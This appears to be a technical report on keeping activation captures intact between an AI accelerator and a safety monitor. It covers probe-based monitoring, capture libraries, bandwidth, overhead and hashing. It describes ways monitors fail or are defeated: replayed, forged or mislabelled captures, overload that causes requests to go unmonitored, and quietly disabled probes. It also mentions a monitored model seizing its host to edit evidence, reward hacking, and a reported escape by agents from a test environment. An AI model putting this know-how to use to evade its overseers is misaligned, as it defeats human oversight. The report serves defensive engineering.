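# Integrity of Activation Captures: Verifying Model Internals between the Accelerator and the Monitor

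## The route from accelerator to monitor and what has to be protected

An activation is an intermediate value that a neural network computes while it processes an input. A large language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of activations for every token, usually a few thousand numbers long, and the chip overwrites most of these vectors soon after the next layer has used them. Some AI companies now use a separate program, the monitor, to read a few of these vectors and check whether the model is, say, helping a user write an exploit or cheating on a task.

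An activation capture is a copy of a model's activations for use elsewhere. The model runs on an accelerator, which is a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. The accelerator sits in a host, the server whose processor, operating system and drivers feed and control it. The monitor may run on another machine. On the way to the monitor, a fault can flip a bit in the capture, a bug can attach the wrong label, and an intruder can swap the capture for a harmless-looking one. The monitor then evaluates something other than what the model did.

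Methods for protecting activation captures come mostly from two other fields. Verified inference checks that a provider ran the model it claims to have run, and confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a program from the operator of the machine it runs on. No published system appears to combine them end to end for monitoring a model by its activations, so much of the work still consists of adapting methods designed for other purposes.

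### Why monitors read activations as well as text

The obvious way to monitor a language model is to have a second language model read what goes in and what comes out. This works, but it could double the cost of serving if the second model is about as capable as the first, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, point out. Their alternative at Google DeepMind is a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind learns a single weight vector w. If xⱼ is the activation vector of token j at some chosen layer, and the text has n tokens, the probe's score is

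(1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

and a score above a threshold triggers a safeguard. The model has already computed every xⱼ in the course of its work, so the probe adds little more than n dot products.

The group's best probes detected prompts seeking help with cyberattacks about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade that sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are less reliable on unfamiliar input. Those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the group changed the architecture, and nothing the group tried did much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

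Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier paired with a probe. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for its first generation of classifiers.

There is fair evidence that activations hold information that the text lacks, so low cost is not the only reason to monitor them. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier catch different cases, and the paper behind the system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that the two perform better together. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared a linear probe with humans, large language models and text classifiers at predicting from a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) whether the final answer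 would be unsafe. The probe, which used the activations behind that reasoning, beat every method that used the text, and it predicted accurately before the reasoning was complete.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that catch cases of reward hacking that chain-of-thought monitors miss. In reward hacking, a model collects the reward for a task without doing what the people who set it wanted. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so its result needs an outside check, but it is consistent with other findings. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, Anthropic translated activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into plain English before release and found signs of reasoning about the evaluator that were absent from the model's own text. Chain-of-thought monitoring may also be getting less reliable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes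 OpenAI's finding that its newer model evades such monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and two stages of automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, in case they missed something. According to the same article, frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Three large laboratories therefore use probes in production, though none seems to rely on them alone.

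Protecting captures does not help against a model that learns during training to evade its probe. The monitor would receive exactly the activations that the model produced and would still misclassify them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) observes that the Google and Anthropic systems target misuse by people and that neither addresses this kind of evasion.

### Following one vector

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer. At two bytes per activation, one layer's vector for a token takes up 8,192 bytes, and the vectors from all 32 layers take up 256 KiB. A monitor might need the vector for token 200 after layer 16. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built DMI-Lib, an open-source library that carries such vectors out of a running model, and their paper, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM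 Inference*, describes most of the route in detail.

The layer's code first writes the vector to the accelerator's memory. The inference engine, which is the serving software that schedules requests and launches the computations, controls this stage. The open-source vLLM is one example. The driver, which is host software that runs beneath the engine, decides which regions of accelerator memory the engine may use.

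The engine will soon reuse the vector's memory, so DMI-Lib immediately copies the vector into a circular staging buffer in reserved accelerator memory. It then writes a 64-byte descriptor containing the vector's position, its length and a "ready" flag. The descriptor goes into memory shared by the accelerator and the host, preferably on the host's side so that the host can check it with little overhead. The request number, token range and shape are in a separate queue in the host's memory, which the software fills before the computation begins, so the descriptor alone does not identify the request. The library manages the staging buffer, but other accelerator code in the same process can generally write to it too.

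A thread on the host watches for descriptors and, once enough have accumulated, starts a transfer across PCIe, the link between the accelerator and the rest of the server. The driver directs the transfer. The machine's owner controls the physical link, including its slots and circuit board.

The vector first arrives in a small area of host memory that the operating system keeps in a fixed place for such transfers, and a second thread then copies it into ordinary memory. The library pairs the bytes with their labels only at this point, by matching each capture to the entry at the head of the queue. It then rebuilds the original array, slices it by request and token, and passes the pieces to a database. The operating system and anyone with administrator rights control this stage. On a rented server, the cloud provider's virtualisation layer runs beneath the operating system.

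If the monitor runs on a different machine, the capture also has to cross a network. It leaves through the host's network card and passes through switches run by a network operator, which may or may not be the company that runs the host. The monitor's operator, a safety team inside the laboratory or perhaps an outside auditor, then takes control of the capture.

The route can be shorter. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that either returns captured states in memory with the generated text or saves them to disk, where analysis code looks them up by run number. A probe can also run on the accelerator itself, so that only its score has to leave. This saves a great deal of bandwidth, but the host still has to deliver the score, and the monitor receives no activations to check it against. The route is longer when a model is spread over several accelerators,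 because each DMI-Lib instance captures only what its own chip holds and the reader has to join the parts by their tags.

Host software takes part in every stage before the monitor, including the two on the accelerator. DMI-Lib's three stated objectives are broad coverage, low overhead and flexibility under hardware limits. Omitting protection against the host is reasonable for a research tool, but a safety system needs it.

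### Five properties a monitor may need

The first requirement for a capture is *unchanged bytes*, meaning that the monitor receives exactly the bits that the accelerator wrote. In bfloat16, a common two-byte number format, flipping only the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In a linear probe, that single value outweighs the other 4,095 in its vector and those from every other token in the text, so the sign of the weight applied to it determines the verdict.

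*Correct labels* mean that the record names the right request, layer and tokens. DMI-Lib pairs captures with labels by their order, so if a bug lost one entry from the label queue, every later vector would get the label meant for the next one. One customer's request for malware could then appear under another customer's account, even though every byte of the captured vectors was intact. A wrong layer number does less obvious damage, since a probe trained on layer 16 can't be expected to give sensible scores on vectors from layer 30.

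*Completeness* means that no capture that should exist is missing. Captures can be missing by design. DMI-Lib's default policy slows the model down when the staging buffer comes under pressure, but users can choose a "best-effort" policy that instead stops observing some requests, such as those that joined the batch most recently. A harmful request that arrives at a busy time could then go unmonitored, and someone who knew about the policy could overload the system on purpose to make this happen.

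*Freshness* fails when the monitor accepts an old capture as current. For example, a monitor might load captures from disk by run number. If today's file failed to save and a file from last week has the same number, the monitor will score last week's harmless conversation and report no problem. An attacker can also cause this deliberately, which security engineers call a replay.

*Origin* means that the values come from the forward pass (the run through the model's layers) that produced the output. Suppose a server answers a request for malware, runs a cake recipe through the same model on the side, and sends the recipe's activations to the monitor under the malware request's number. The network delivers the bytes unchanged, the capture is at most minutes old, and every token has a vector. The label is false, as in the queue accident, but here an audit could not find a correct capture of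 the malware request under another label, because none exists. Origin is the hardest of the five properties to establish because nothing in a list of 4,096 numbers shows where a chip computed them.

Few monitors need all five in full. A researcher who averages over a million prompts can tolerate some dropped requests. A monitor that has to stop a running agent needs captures within seconds. An investigator who reconstructs an incident a month later can work with old data, but missing captures may ruin the investigation.

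### Four sources of failure

How hard these properties are to secure depends on what causes the failure. The mildest cause is an *accidental fault*, such as a flipped memory cell, a worn connector, or a power loss halfway through a write. Hardware already catches many of these errors, because data-centre accelerators usually have error-correcting memory, and PCIe and Ethernet attach a checksum to each packet. But a packet checksum covers only one hop. If a bit flips in a buffer between two hops, the next link computes a valid checksum over the wrong data.

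*Faulty software* is worse because it can consistently produce wrong captures that look well formed. A typical bug would be a capture routine that reads accelerator memory after the engine has reused it. The capture has the right size and plausible numbers, but it contains activations from another request, and any check computed after that point will match the wrong data.

*Compromised host software* differs from a fault or a bug because an attacker with administrator rights on the host can react to the defence. The attacker can do anything a bug can do, at a time they choose, and can also read secret keys from the host's memory, pause the capture thread, replay old files and compute a new hash for a forged capture.

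The monitored model belongs in this class if it gains control of the host, because it could then edit the evidence about itself. A model that can only emit text can influence its own activations but cannot alter the copies. There is some precedent for a model gaining such control. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, says that OpenAI agents which had escaped their test environment in July 2026 later obtained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws the lesson that sandboxing alone is not enough to contain highly capable models, and describes virtual machines that separate a model's workload from the underlying computer.

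The strongest adversary is *an owner with physical access*, who has the administrator's powers and can also put a device between the accelerator and its slot, tap the memory lines, or replace firmware and even whole chips. A laboratory that monitors its own model on its own servers can usually leave this adversary aside, but it becomes the main concern when the monitor serves a regulator, a customer or a foreign government that does not trust the laboratory.

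### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value computed from a piece of data. Finding different data with the same hash is infeasible. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces the 8,192 bytes of the example vector to 32 bytes, and changing any bit of the vector gives a different hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who replaces a capture can also replace the hash sent with it.

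A *message authentication code* (MAC) closes that gap by using a secret key to compute a tag. Only holders of the key can produce or check the tag, so a forgery made without the key fails the check. A capture's *integrity record* consists of a hash or a MAC and the labels that identify the capture's request, layer and tokens.

Anyone who can verify a MAC could also forge one. A *digital signature* avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key that anyone can use to verify. Signing takes more computation than a MAC, so designers often sign one short value that represents many captures.

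A *Merkle tree* provides such a value. The program hashes each capture, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. A monitor needs only about 20 further hashes, or 640 bytes, to check one capture out of a million against the root.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes some data so that its owner can reveal the data later and others can check it. One way to make a commitment is to hash the data together with a random number, which stops outsiders from guessing the contents. If a host must hand over a Merkle root of its captures before it learns which ones the monitor will inspect, it cannot tailor them to the inspection.

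Unlike these tools, which all concern data, *attestation* concerns the machine. It is a statement about the hardware's identity and the firmware or software it has loaded, signed with a key inside the hardware. Confidential computing depends on it. A verifier learns from it which code started, but still has to decide whether to trust that code.

The *trusted computing base* of a security claim is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the claim to hold. If the host hashes a capture after it has crossed PCIe, the claim that these are the bytes the accelerator wrote depends on the accelerator, the driver, the operating system, the inference engine and the capture library. Hashing on the accelerator with a key the host cannot access can shorten that list, but only if the host also cannot load different code onto the accelerator or change the vector before it is hashed.

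## Capturing activations without slowing the model too much

Every later check on a capture starts from the capture code's copy, so that code has to copy the right values. It also has to be fast, because an operator has a reason to switch off anything that noticeably slows the model. The slowdown depends mostly on how much data the code copies for the monitor and whether the copying interrupts the accelerator's work.

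### Choosing layers, tokens and a numeric format

A probe works only on the layer it was trained on, so developers have to choose layers before deployment, usually by sweeping across candidates. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a tool for detecting models whose safety training has been removed. The tool runs pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through a model, measures how far apart the two groups of activations lie at each layer between 40% and 80% of the model's depth (layers 32 to 64 in an 80-layer model), and keeps the layer with the widest gap. This takes about 15 forward passes and less than 30 seconds. The tool picks a layer separately for each concept it tests, and a monitor with several probes may likewise need several layers.

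Capturing more layers doesn't guarantee better detection. One model in Messenger's sample, an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, complied with nearly all the harmful requests in a behavioural test. Its activations still clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts at every layer between 20% and 90% of its depth, so capturing any of those layers would not have revealed this compliance.

The label on a capture has to name the exact point within the layer, because "layer 40" alone is ambiguous. A layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which many probes read. The inference engine vLLM stores this total in two parts, and *VERS* (2026), which describes a method for editing activations during generation, adds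 them to get the full residual stream. A hook that copied only one part would deliver a vector of the right length with the wrong values. The last layer is also ambiguous, because the states that vLLM's own capture feature saves there have not gone through the model's final normalisation step, according to the feature's documentation, *extract hidden states*.

The choice of tokens affects the volume much more. Messenger's tool reads only the final token of each prompt, as does vLLM Hook, the IBM plug-in, in its sample configuration. A probe that averages over the whole text needs every token. The experiment in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) did too, and used vLLM Hook to record attention inputs at every position. For a 1,000-token prompt, capturing every token produces a thousand times as much data as capturing only the last. The final token is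 enough for a quick verdict on a prompt, but it does little to help an investigator find the passage that caused the verdict.

The simplest numeric format for captures is the one the model already uses, normally bfloat16 at two bytes per value. Converting them to 32-bit numbers doubles the traffic without adding information, while converting them to one byte per value halves it but loses precision. Probes may well still work at that precision. When Messenger compressed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to four bits, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts changed by at most 4.4%, though this evidence is indirect because Messenger rounded the weights, not the captured activations. Rounding a capture changes its hash, so the system has to do any conversion before it computes the hash.

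### How much bandwidth a capture needs

Consider a model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 values wide. At two bytes per value, one layer produces 16,384 bytes per token, so the capture traffic is

layers × tokens per second × 16,384 bytes per second.

The model processes tokens much faster during *prefill*, when it handles all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, than during *decode*, when it produces the reply one token at a time for each request. A busy server might handle 5,000 tokens a second on average and 50,000 during a burst of long prompts.

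| Layers captured | At 5,000 tokens a second | At 50,000 prompt tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 GB/s | 0.8 GB/s |
| 3 | 0.25 GB/s | 2.5 GB/s |
| 80 | 6.6 GB/s | 65.5 GB/s |

NVIDIA's H100 accelerator has 16 PCIe 5.0 lanes, each running at 32 gigabits per second. After encoding overhead of 2 bits in every 130, the link carries at most about 63 GB/s in each direction. Packet headers and the server's other transfers reduce that further. Capturing activations from three layers at 5,000 tokens a second uses 0.4% of the link, and capturing all 80 layers uses about a tenth. During the burst of prompts, capturing all 80 layers requires slightly more than the link's full capacity.

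A model of this size doesn't fit on one H100, since its weights alone occupy about 140 GB and the chip has 80 GB. The operator would spread it over several accelerators, each with its own link. How much the extra links help depends on what the monitor captures. Under tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the chips, each chip holds the attention queries and keys for its own share of the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block). *Masking Stale Observations* ran a 35-billion-parameter model on two H100s this way, saving each chip's share separately and joining the shares afterwards. The residual stream, however, normally exists in full on every chip, so exporting it from all of them would multiply the total traffic. If each of eight chips instead exported ten of the 80 layers, the burst would put only 8.2 GB/s on each link.

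Network and storage capacity also limit capture. A rate of 65.5 GB/s is 524 gigabits per second, which exceeds the capacity of a 400-gigabit network card. Storage fills quickly even at modest rates. At 5,000 tokens a second, three layers produce about 21 terabytes a day, and all 80 layers produce about 566.

Attention patterns are far larger than any of this because they contain a weight for every pair of tokens. Llama 3.1 70B has 64 attention heads, so for a 4,000-token prompt, the attention weights of a single layer take up 64 × 4,000 × 4,000 × 2 bytes, or about 2 GB. The same layer's residual stream takes up 66 MB for that prompt.

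### CUDA Graphs and the cost of Python hooks

The easiest way to capture activations slows a model down even when it captures very little data, because it interferes with how the host sends work to the accelerator. This usually becomes a problem before bandwidth does.

An accelerator runs small programs called kernels, and one forward pass of a large model uses hundreds of them. In *eager mode*, Python code on the host launches the kernels one after another. Each launch takes a few microseconds. During decode, many kernels finish in about the same time, so the accelerator is idle much of the time, waiting for the next launch.

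NVIDIA's CUDA Graphs feature removes most of the waiting. The serving engine records the whole sequence of kernels once, then replays it with a single instruction. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that serving engines record the forward pass for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad each real batch to fit. Each replay of a recording uses the same array shapes and memory addresses, and runs without involving the host's processor.

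PyTorch, the framework in which most open models are written, lets a developer attach a Python function, called a forward hook, to any module of a model. PyTorch calls the hook each time the module finishes. But the hook runs on the host, and a replayed graph never returns to Python between layers, so the engine has to go back to eager mode, which is slower. A typical hook adds a second delay by copying the activations to host memory and blocking the next computation until the copy is complete. It also can capture only the inputs and outputs of modules, not values computed and consumed inside them.

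Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown on Llama 3.1 8B with two research tools that use eager mode. They changed the activations of a single layer, which requires the same access as capturing them. The average time between output tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. It rose by 1.2% with their own system, OrigaMI, which puts the operation inside the recorded graph.

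For a monitor, a hook that doesn't run is more dangerous than one that runs slowly. A graph replay that skips a hook raises no error, and a program that reads the hook's buffer may get values left over from an earlier step. In *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) report three comparable bugs in their own probes of the memory that attention blocks keep between tokens. One probe overwrote its own results from layer to layer, another read accelerator memory that no program had filled, and a third sat on a path that the model never took. All of these experiments finished normally and gave plausible numbers. The group now checks coverage, meaning whether the probe observed what it should have, before looking at any other result.

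Some engines have built-in ways to output activations without hooks. The Hugging Face library can return the activations of every layer with the generated text, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM has a debug interface, and vLLM can save the activations of chosen layers to files. These are easier to set up than custom hooks, but each works with only one engine and usually outputs only a fixed list of values. They can also waste memory. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the Hugging Face option ran out of accelerator memory with 64 requests in a batch because it holds all the activations until the batch is complete.

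vLLM's feature has a limitation that matters for origin. Its documentation lists uses such as training small draft models and offline analysis, for which activations from prefill are enough. Yu and colleagues found that the version they examined captured nothing during decode. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, from the group behind DMI-Lib, likewise lists capture in both phases as an advantage of its own library. A monitor that wanted activations for a reply would have to feed the finished reply back into vLLM as a prompt. The vectors would then come from a second forward pass, and they would be evidence about the reply only to the extent that the two passes agree.

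### How DMI-Lib copies inside the graph

The alternative is to make the copy one of the recorded kernels, as DMI-Lib does (Yu et al., May 2026).

Before the engine records its graphs, the library inserts a component called a HookPoint wherever the developer wants to capture a value. Each HookPoint takes two lines of code and can be placed inside a module. When the engine records the forward pass, it also records the HookPoint's copy kernel, so each replay performs the copy without running Python.

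The kernel copies the activations into the *payload ring*, the staging buffer in accelerator memory. A ring buffer is a fixed region that the writer fills from beginning to end, then refills from the beginning, reusing space the reader has already emptied. Up to 64 groups of 256 threads share the copying, and each thread moves 16 bytes at a time. An H100's memory can move terabytes per second, so this copy is much faster than any transfer to the host.

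The last group of threads to finish then writes the descriptor into a second ring, the *descriptor ring*. The group writes the position and length of the data, executes an instruction that makes all earlier writes visible to the host, and only then sets the "ready" flag. Without that instruction, the host could find the flag set and fetch an incomplete vector.

The host thread that collects the data, called the *drain thread*, starts a transfer when enough entries or bytes have accumulated or when a time limit has passed. The transfer runs while the accelerator computes the next step.

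DMI-Lib attaches the labels last, taking them from the queue that the host fills in advance. Attaching them on the accelerator would involve the host in the middle of a replay, which the design is meant to avoid. However, one lost queue entry shifts every later label, so a safety system needs a stronger way to bind labels to data.

Serving engines regroup their batches at every step, and when one request finishes, another takes its row. This makes it harder to track which activations belong to which request. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that blocks a model's output when a probe or similar detector finds harmful activity. When the researchers no longer tied the detector's accumulated state to individual requests or reset it for each new one, ordinary batching, with no attack on the system, let through 878 responses to harmful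 prompts that the same policy otherwise blocked.

DMI-Lib is no longer unusual in capturing activations inside the graph. OrigaMI and LMSM both work with recorded or compiled execution, and so does the current version of vLLM Hook, where Ko and colleagues keep Python hooks only as an option for eager mode. ProjectDMX's *DMI* page labels DMI-Lib a "research preview". All of its about 10,500 lines of code belong to the trusted computing base of any claim about its captures.

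### What the tests found

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on one 80 GB H100. For the offline tests, they ran 500 requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations through the Hugging Face library. With seven hooks in every layer (224 to 280 in total), DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% to the running time. PyTorch hooks at the same positions added 34.0–59.8%, and NNsight added 54.1–71.2%.

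In a simpler test that captured one vector per layer plus two values at the end of the model, DMI-Lib added 1.0–3.3% overhead. The best competitor, a hand-written generation loop using Hugging Face's own outputs, added 20.0–42.5%.

For online serving, the group sent requests to vLLM at random intervals, at average rates from 1 to 256 a second, and captured the activations of every layer. DMI-Lib added about 6% overhead on average under moderate load. At rates up to 16 requests a second, it increased the time per output token by less than 10% for every model. In one example, the time for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. TensorRT-LLM's debug interface roughly doubled the time per token even at one request a second.

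vLLM Hook did far worse in the same tests. At one request a second, users waited 152–252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12–34 milliseconds without it. But the group tested version 0, which copied activations synchronously and prevented the engine from using CUDA Graphs. Version 1 keeps the graphs, and Ko and colleagues describe its overhead during decode as small. They give no figure, so the comparison between the two tools is open again.

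A separate experiment on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B shows why DMI-Lib is fast. The complete library added 1.36% to the time of a prefill step and 5.05% to that of a decode step. Without its ring buffers, it fell back on Python-style callbacks, and the overhead rose to 21.63% and 63.67%. About 95% of the extra decode time came from slower computation and the rest from data transfer. Losing graph replay therefore adds more time than moving the activations, at least when the link has spare capacity.

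The capture also takes memory that the engine could otherwise use for more requests. On Qwen3-14B with a 2 GB ring and a compiled model, the largest batch that fit in memory fell from 124 requests to 116.

The headline figures come from the library's developers and don't cover every kind of load. Prefill is harder than decode because it produces activations faster. In a prefill benchmark on Qwen3-4B, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* reports that DMI-Lib's overhead was 14.0% for a single prompt and 2.7% for a batch of 32. vLLM's own feature captured less data but had an overhead of 20.4% for a single prompt and 41.7% for the batch. The largest model in any of these DMI-Lib tests has 14 billion parameters. With that model spread over two or four accelerators, the overhead stayed between 1.72% and 3.3%. This is encouraging for larger systems, but DMI-Lib remains untested on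 a 70-billion-parameter model.

Two other groups got similar results with designs that evaluate activations on the accelerator. Blum and colleagues report an average throughput loss of 1.84% across nine applications and four models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues kept at least 96% of vLLM's normal throughput with every detector they tried. Three separate teams have thus found that accessing a model's internals can reduce throughput by only a few percent if the code stays inside the graph.

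### When captures outrun the link

Software cannot export data faster than the link carries it. Yu and colleagues tested this limit with a prefill-only workload. A small set of DMI-Lib hooks stayed within the link's capacity and added 12.9–31.6% overhead. Turning on all 325 hooks, including those for attention patterns, raised the overhead to 575–726%, so the work took roughly seven to eight times as long as it did without capture. PyTorch hooks reached 807% under the same load, so DMI-Lib lost most of its advantage.

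A larger ring buffer only postpones the slowdown. In the 70B example, a burst of prompts produces 65.5 GB/s, and the link carries at most 63 GB/s. An empty 2 GB ring would fill in 0.8 seconds. If other traffic left 55 GB/s for captures, the ring would fill in about 0.2 seconds.

DMI-Lib first reduces overhead by capturing less. Before a run begins, the user chooses which hooks to enable, and the graph omits the copy kernels for the rest. With hooks selected this way, the overhead stayed between 0.4% and 16.9%. However, changing the hooks normally requires the engine to record its graphs again. Blum and colleagues timed a vLLM restart at 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, most of it spent on recording. OrigaMI instead switches individual kernels on and off within an existing graph in microseconds. This is convenient for operators, but it also lets someone with access to the serving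 interface disable a probe without a restart that colleagues might notice.

If the ring still fills up with the chosen hooks, a manager on the host applies one of DMI-Lib's two policies. Under the default, *completeness*, the manager checks the ring before each forward pass. If it is too full, the manager pauses the model until the drain thread has emptied the ring.

The *best-effort* policy answers some requests without capturing their activations. The manager writes a list of the requests to capture, and the copy kernel reads this list at each step and copies only the matching rows, so the recorded graph doesn't change. In the overload test, this cut the overhead from 692% to 55.8%.

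Dropping the newest requests first keeps the older ones, which are closer to finishing and will leave complete records. The user can instead keep requests that match a rule, such as having a prompt that begins with certain words or an ID on a list. A rule about the prompt's wording is risky for a safety monitor, because the person writing the prompt may be the person the monitor is meant to catch. Rules based on account or request IDs are harder to exploit. Either way, the monitor needs a separate record of what the system dropped, or it can't tell an unmonitored request from one that never existed.

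LMSM handles missing data more strictly. It holds each response until the required evaluations have finished, and it records whether each evaluation completed, was never due or failed for lack of data. In the group's tests, it refused every request whose evidence had been deliberately removed. This closes the gap left by best-effort capture, but an overload would then cause refused or delayed answers.

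Running probes on the accelerator removes almost all the traffic from the link, since only the probes' outputs have to cross it. In OrigaMI, a probe's output is typically a few bytes per request. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a monitor that processes each layer's activations as the layer runs, without buffering them. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Sparse autoencoders need more computation than linear probes. Blum and colleagues found that running one on a single layer raised the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and running them on five layers raised it by 13.5–42.8%.

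A designer could export scores for all requests and full activation vectors for a random sample, so that the scores can be checked. For the 70B model at 5,000 tokens a second, exporting activations from three layers for every request and from all 80 layers for 1% of requests would need about 0.3 GB/s.

### How capture can change the model's output

Yu and colleagues found that some HookPoints change what the model computes, even though they only copy activations. This happens because compilers often fuse several operations into one kernel to save time, which keeps the intermediate result on the chip at 32-bit precision. A HookPoint between two such operations forces the result to be written to memory in the model's storage format, and the next operation uses the rounded value. In bfloat16, for example, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so an intermediate value of 1.003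 becomes 1.

The group compared the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B, running in vLLM, with and without hooks. Hooks at most positions left the output bit-for-bit identical. In bfloat16, hooks on the attention block's query and key vectors changed the output, while hooks on the value vectors and inside the MLP block did not. In 32-bit precision, no hook at any position the group could reach changed the output.

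Hooks cannot capture attention weights from FlashAttention, the fused kernel that modern engines use, because it never writes the weights to the accelerator's main memory. To capture them in the 325-hook test, the group had to use a slower attention method. Blum and colleagues wrote a modified kernel that exports only the weights above a threshold. Their kernel raised the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for computing the weights a second time.

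The numerical changes from a HookPoint are small, and most don't affect the generated text. But a model picks each token by comparing scores, and when two candidates are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one it picks. Every later token is then generated from different preceding text. Blum and colleagues checked that their system produced the same tokens as unmodified vLLM when it was only reading activations. This is useful evidence that the text is unchanged, but it is a weaker test than comparing every bit, because the activations can differ slightly while the tokens stay the same.

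Batching, like hooks, can cause such differences. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with ordinary GPU kernels, the numbers computed for one request can depend slightly on which other requests share its batch. vLLM has a mode that removes this effect but lowers throughput.

An operator can account for the effect of hooks by treating them as part of the model's configuration. Safety evaluations should run with the same hooks as production, since that is the version people will use. The integrity record should also list the active hooks, because anyone who later recomputes the activations must run the same graph to have a chance of matching them exactly.

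## Hashing a capture and checking it before use

Even a perfect copy of the activations can change between the accelerator and the probe. To detect this, the capture code hashes the copy as early as it can, and the monitor repeats the calculation on what it receives. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. The capture code writes the activations as bytes in an agreed encoding.
2. It divides the bytes into chunks and hashes them.
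3. It adds the labels, then authenticates the labels and the hash together.
4. It sends the data and the integrity record to the monitor.
5. The monitor copies both into memory that nothing else can write to.
6. It recomputes the hash from this copy and checks the hash, the authentication and the labels.
7. If everything matches, it passes the same copy to the probe.

The closest published systems have other purposes, such as signing stored models or checking that a rented model is the one the customer paid for.

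### Agreeing on the bytes

Hash functions work on bytes, so the capture code and the monitor must turn the same numbers into the same bytes. The running example is a vector of 4,096 activations from Llama 3.1 8B, for token 200 after layer 16. The encoding must specify the number format (here bfloat16), the order of the two bytes within each number and the order of the numbers. It's safest to copy the bits unchanged, because converting the values to text and back can silently alter them, for example by turning negative zero into ordinary zero.

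The encoding must also include the shape, because the same 8,192 bytes could hold one vector of 4,096 values or two vectors of 2,048. Labels can also be ambiguous if a program joins them as plain text. Request 12 at layer 3 and request 1 at layer 23 would both become "123" and get the same hash. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for proving to customers which model answered them. Its encoding avoids this problem by giving every field a type and a length, and it also distinguishes an absent field from an empty one. A capture format can be simpler if every label is a number of fixed width, such as eight bytes for the request and two for the layer.

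When a model is spread over several accelerators, each may hold only part of the array. Each chip can hash its own part, and a short final step can combine the hashes in a fixed order. This avoids the extra traffic between chips that gathering the parts in one place would add. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), at Intel Labs, use this approach for model weights in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. It also suits captures, because a failed check points to one chip. The record has to include the number of parts, or the monitor won't detect a missing one.

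### Dividing the capture into chunks

SHA-256 processes its input 64 bytes at a time, and each step needs the result of the previous one. Hashing a single long input therefore uses one thread and leaves thousands of others on the accelerator idle. A Merkle tree splits the input into chunks that threads can hash in parallel, which leaves only the short chunk hashes to combine.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses chunks of 8,192 bytes by default, the size of one vector in the running example. That works well for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, where 1,000 threads can hash one vector each. During decode, however, each request produces only one vector per layer at a time. A single thread would process its 128 pieces of 64 bytes in sequence, which probably takes a few tenths of a millisecond, while the whole model needs only about seven milliseconds per token. With chunks of 1,024 bytes, eight threads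 can share the vector and finish several times faster, though combining the results takes a few extra hashes.

Hashing each number in a vector separately adds work without helping a monitor, because a probe reads whole vectors. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes every number a leaf of the tree because it settles disputes by checking individual values on a blockchain. With SHA-256, such a tree over 4,096 values takes about 12,300 runs of the function's inner step, compared with 129 for hashing the vector in one piece.

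The tree also needs to keep chunks and intermediate hashes apart. Otherwise, an attacker could take two neighbouring 32-byte hashes from inside the tree and present them as 64 bytes of captured data. A short prefix prevents this:

hᵢ = H("leaf" ‖ i ‖ cᵢ) for chunk number i, and
H("node" ‖ left ‖ right) for each pair above it.

Here H is the hash function, cᵢ is the chunk's bytes, and ‖ means joining end to end.

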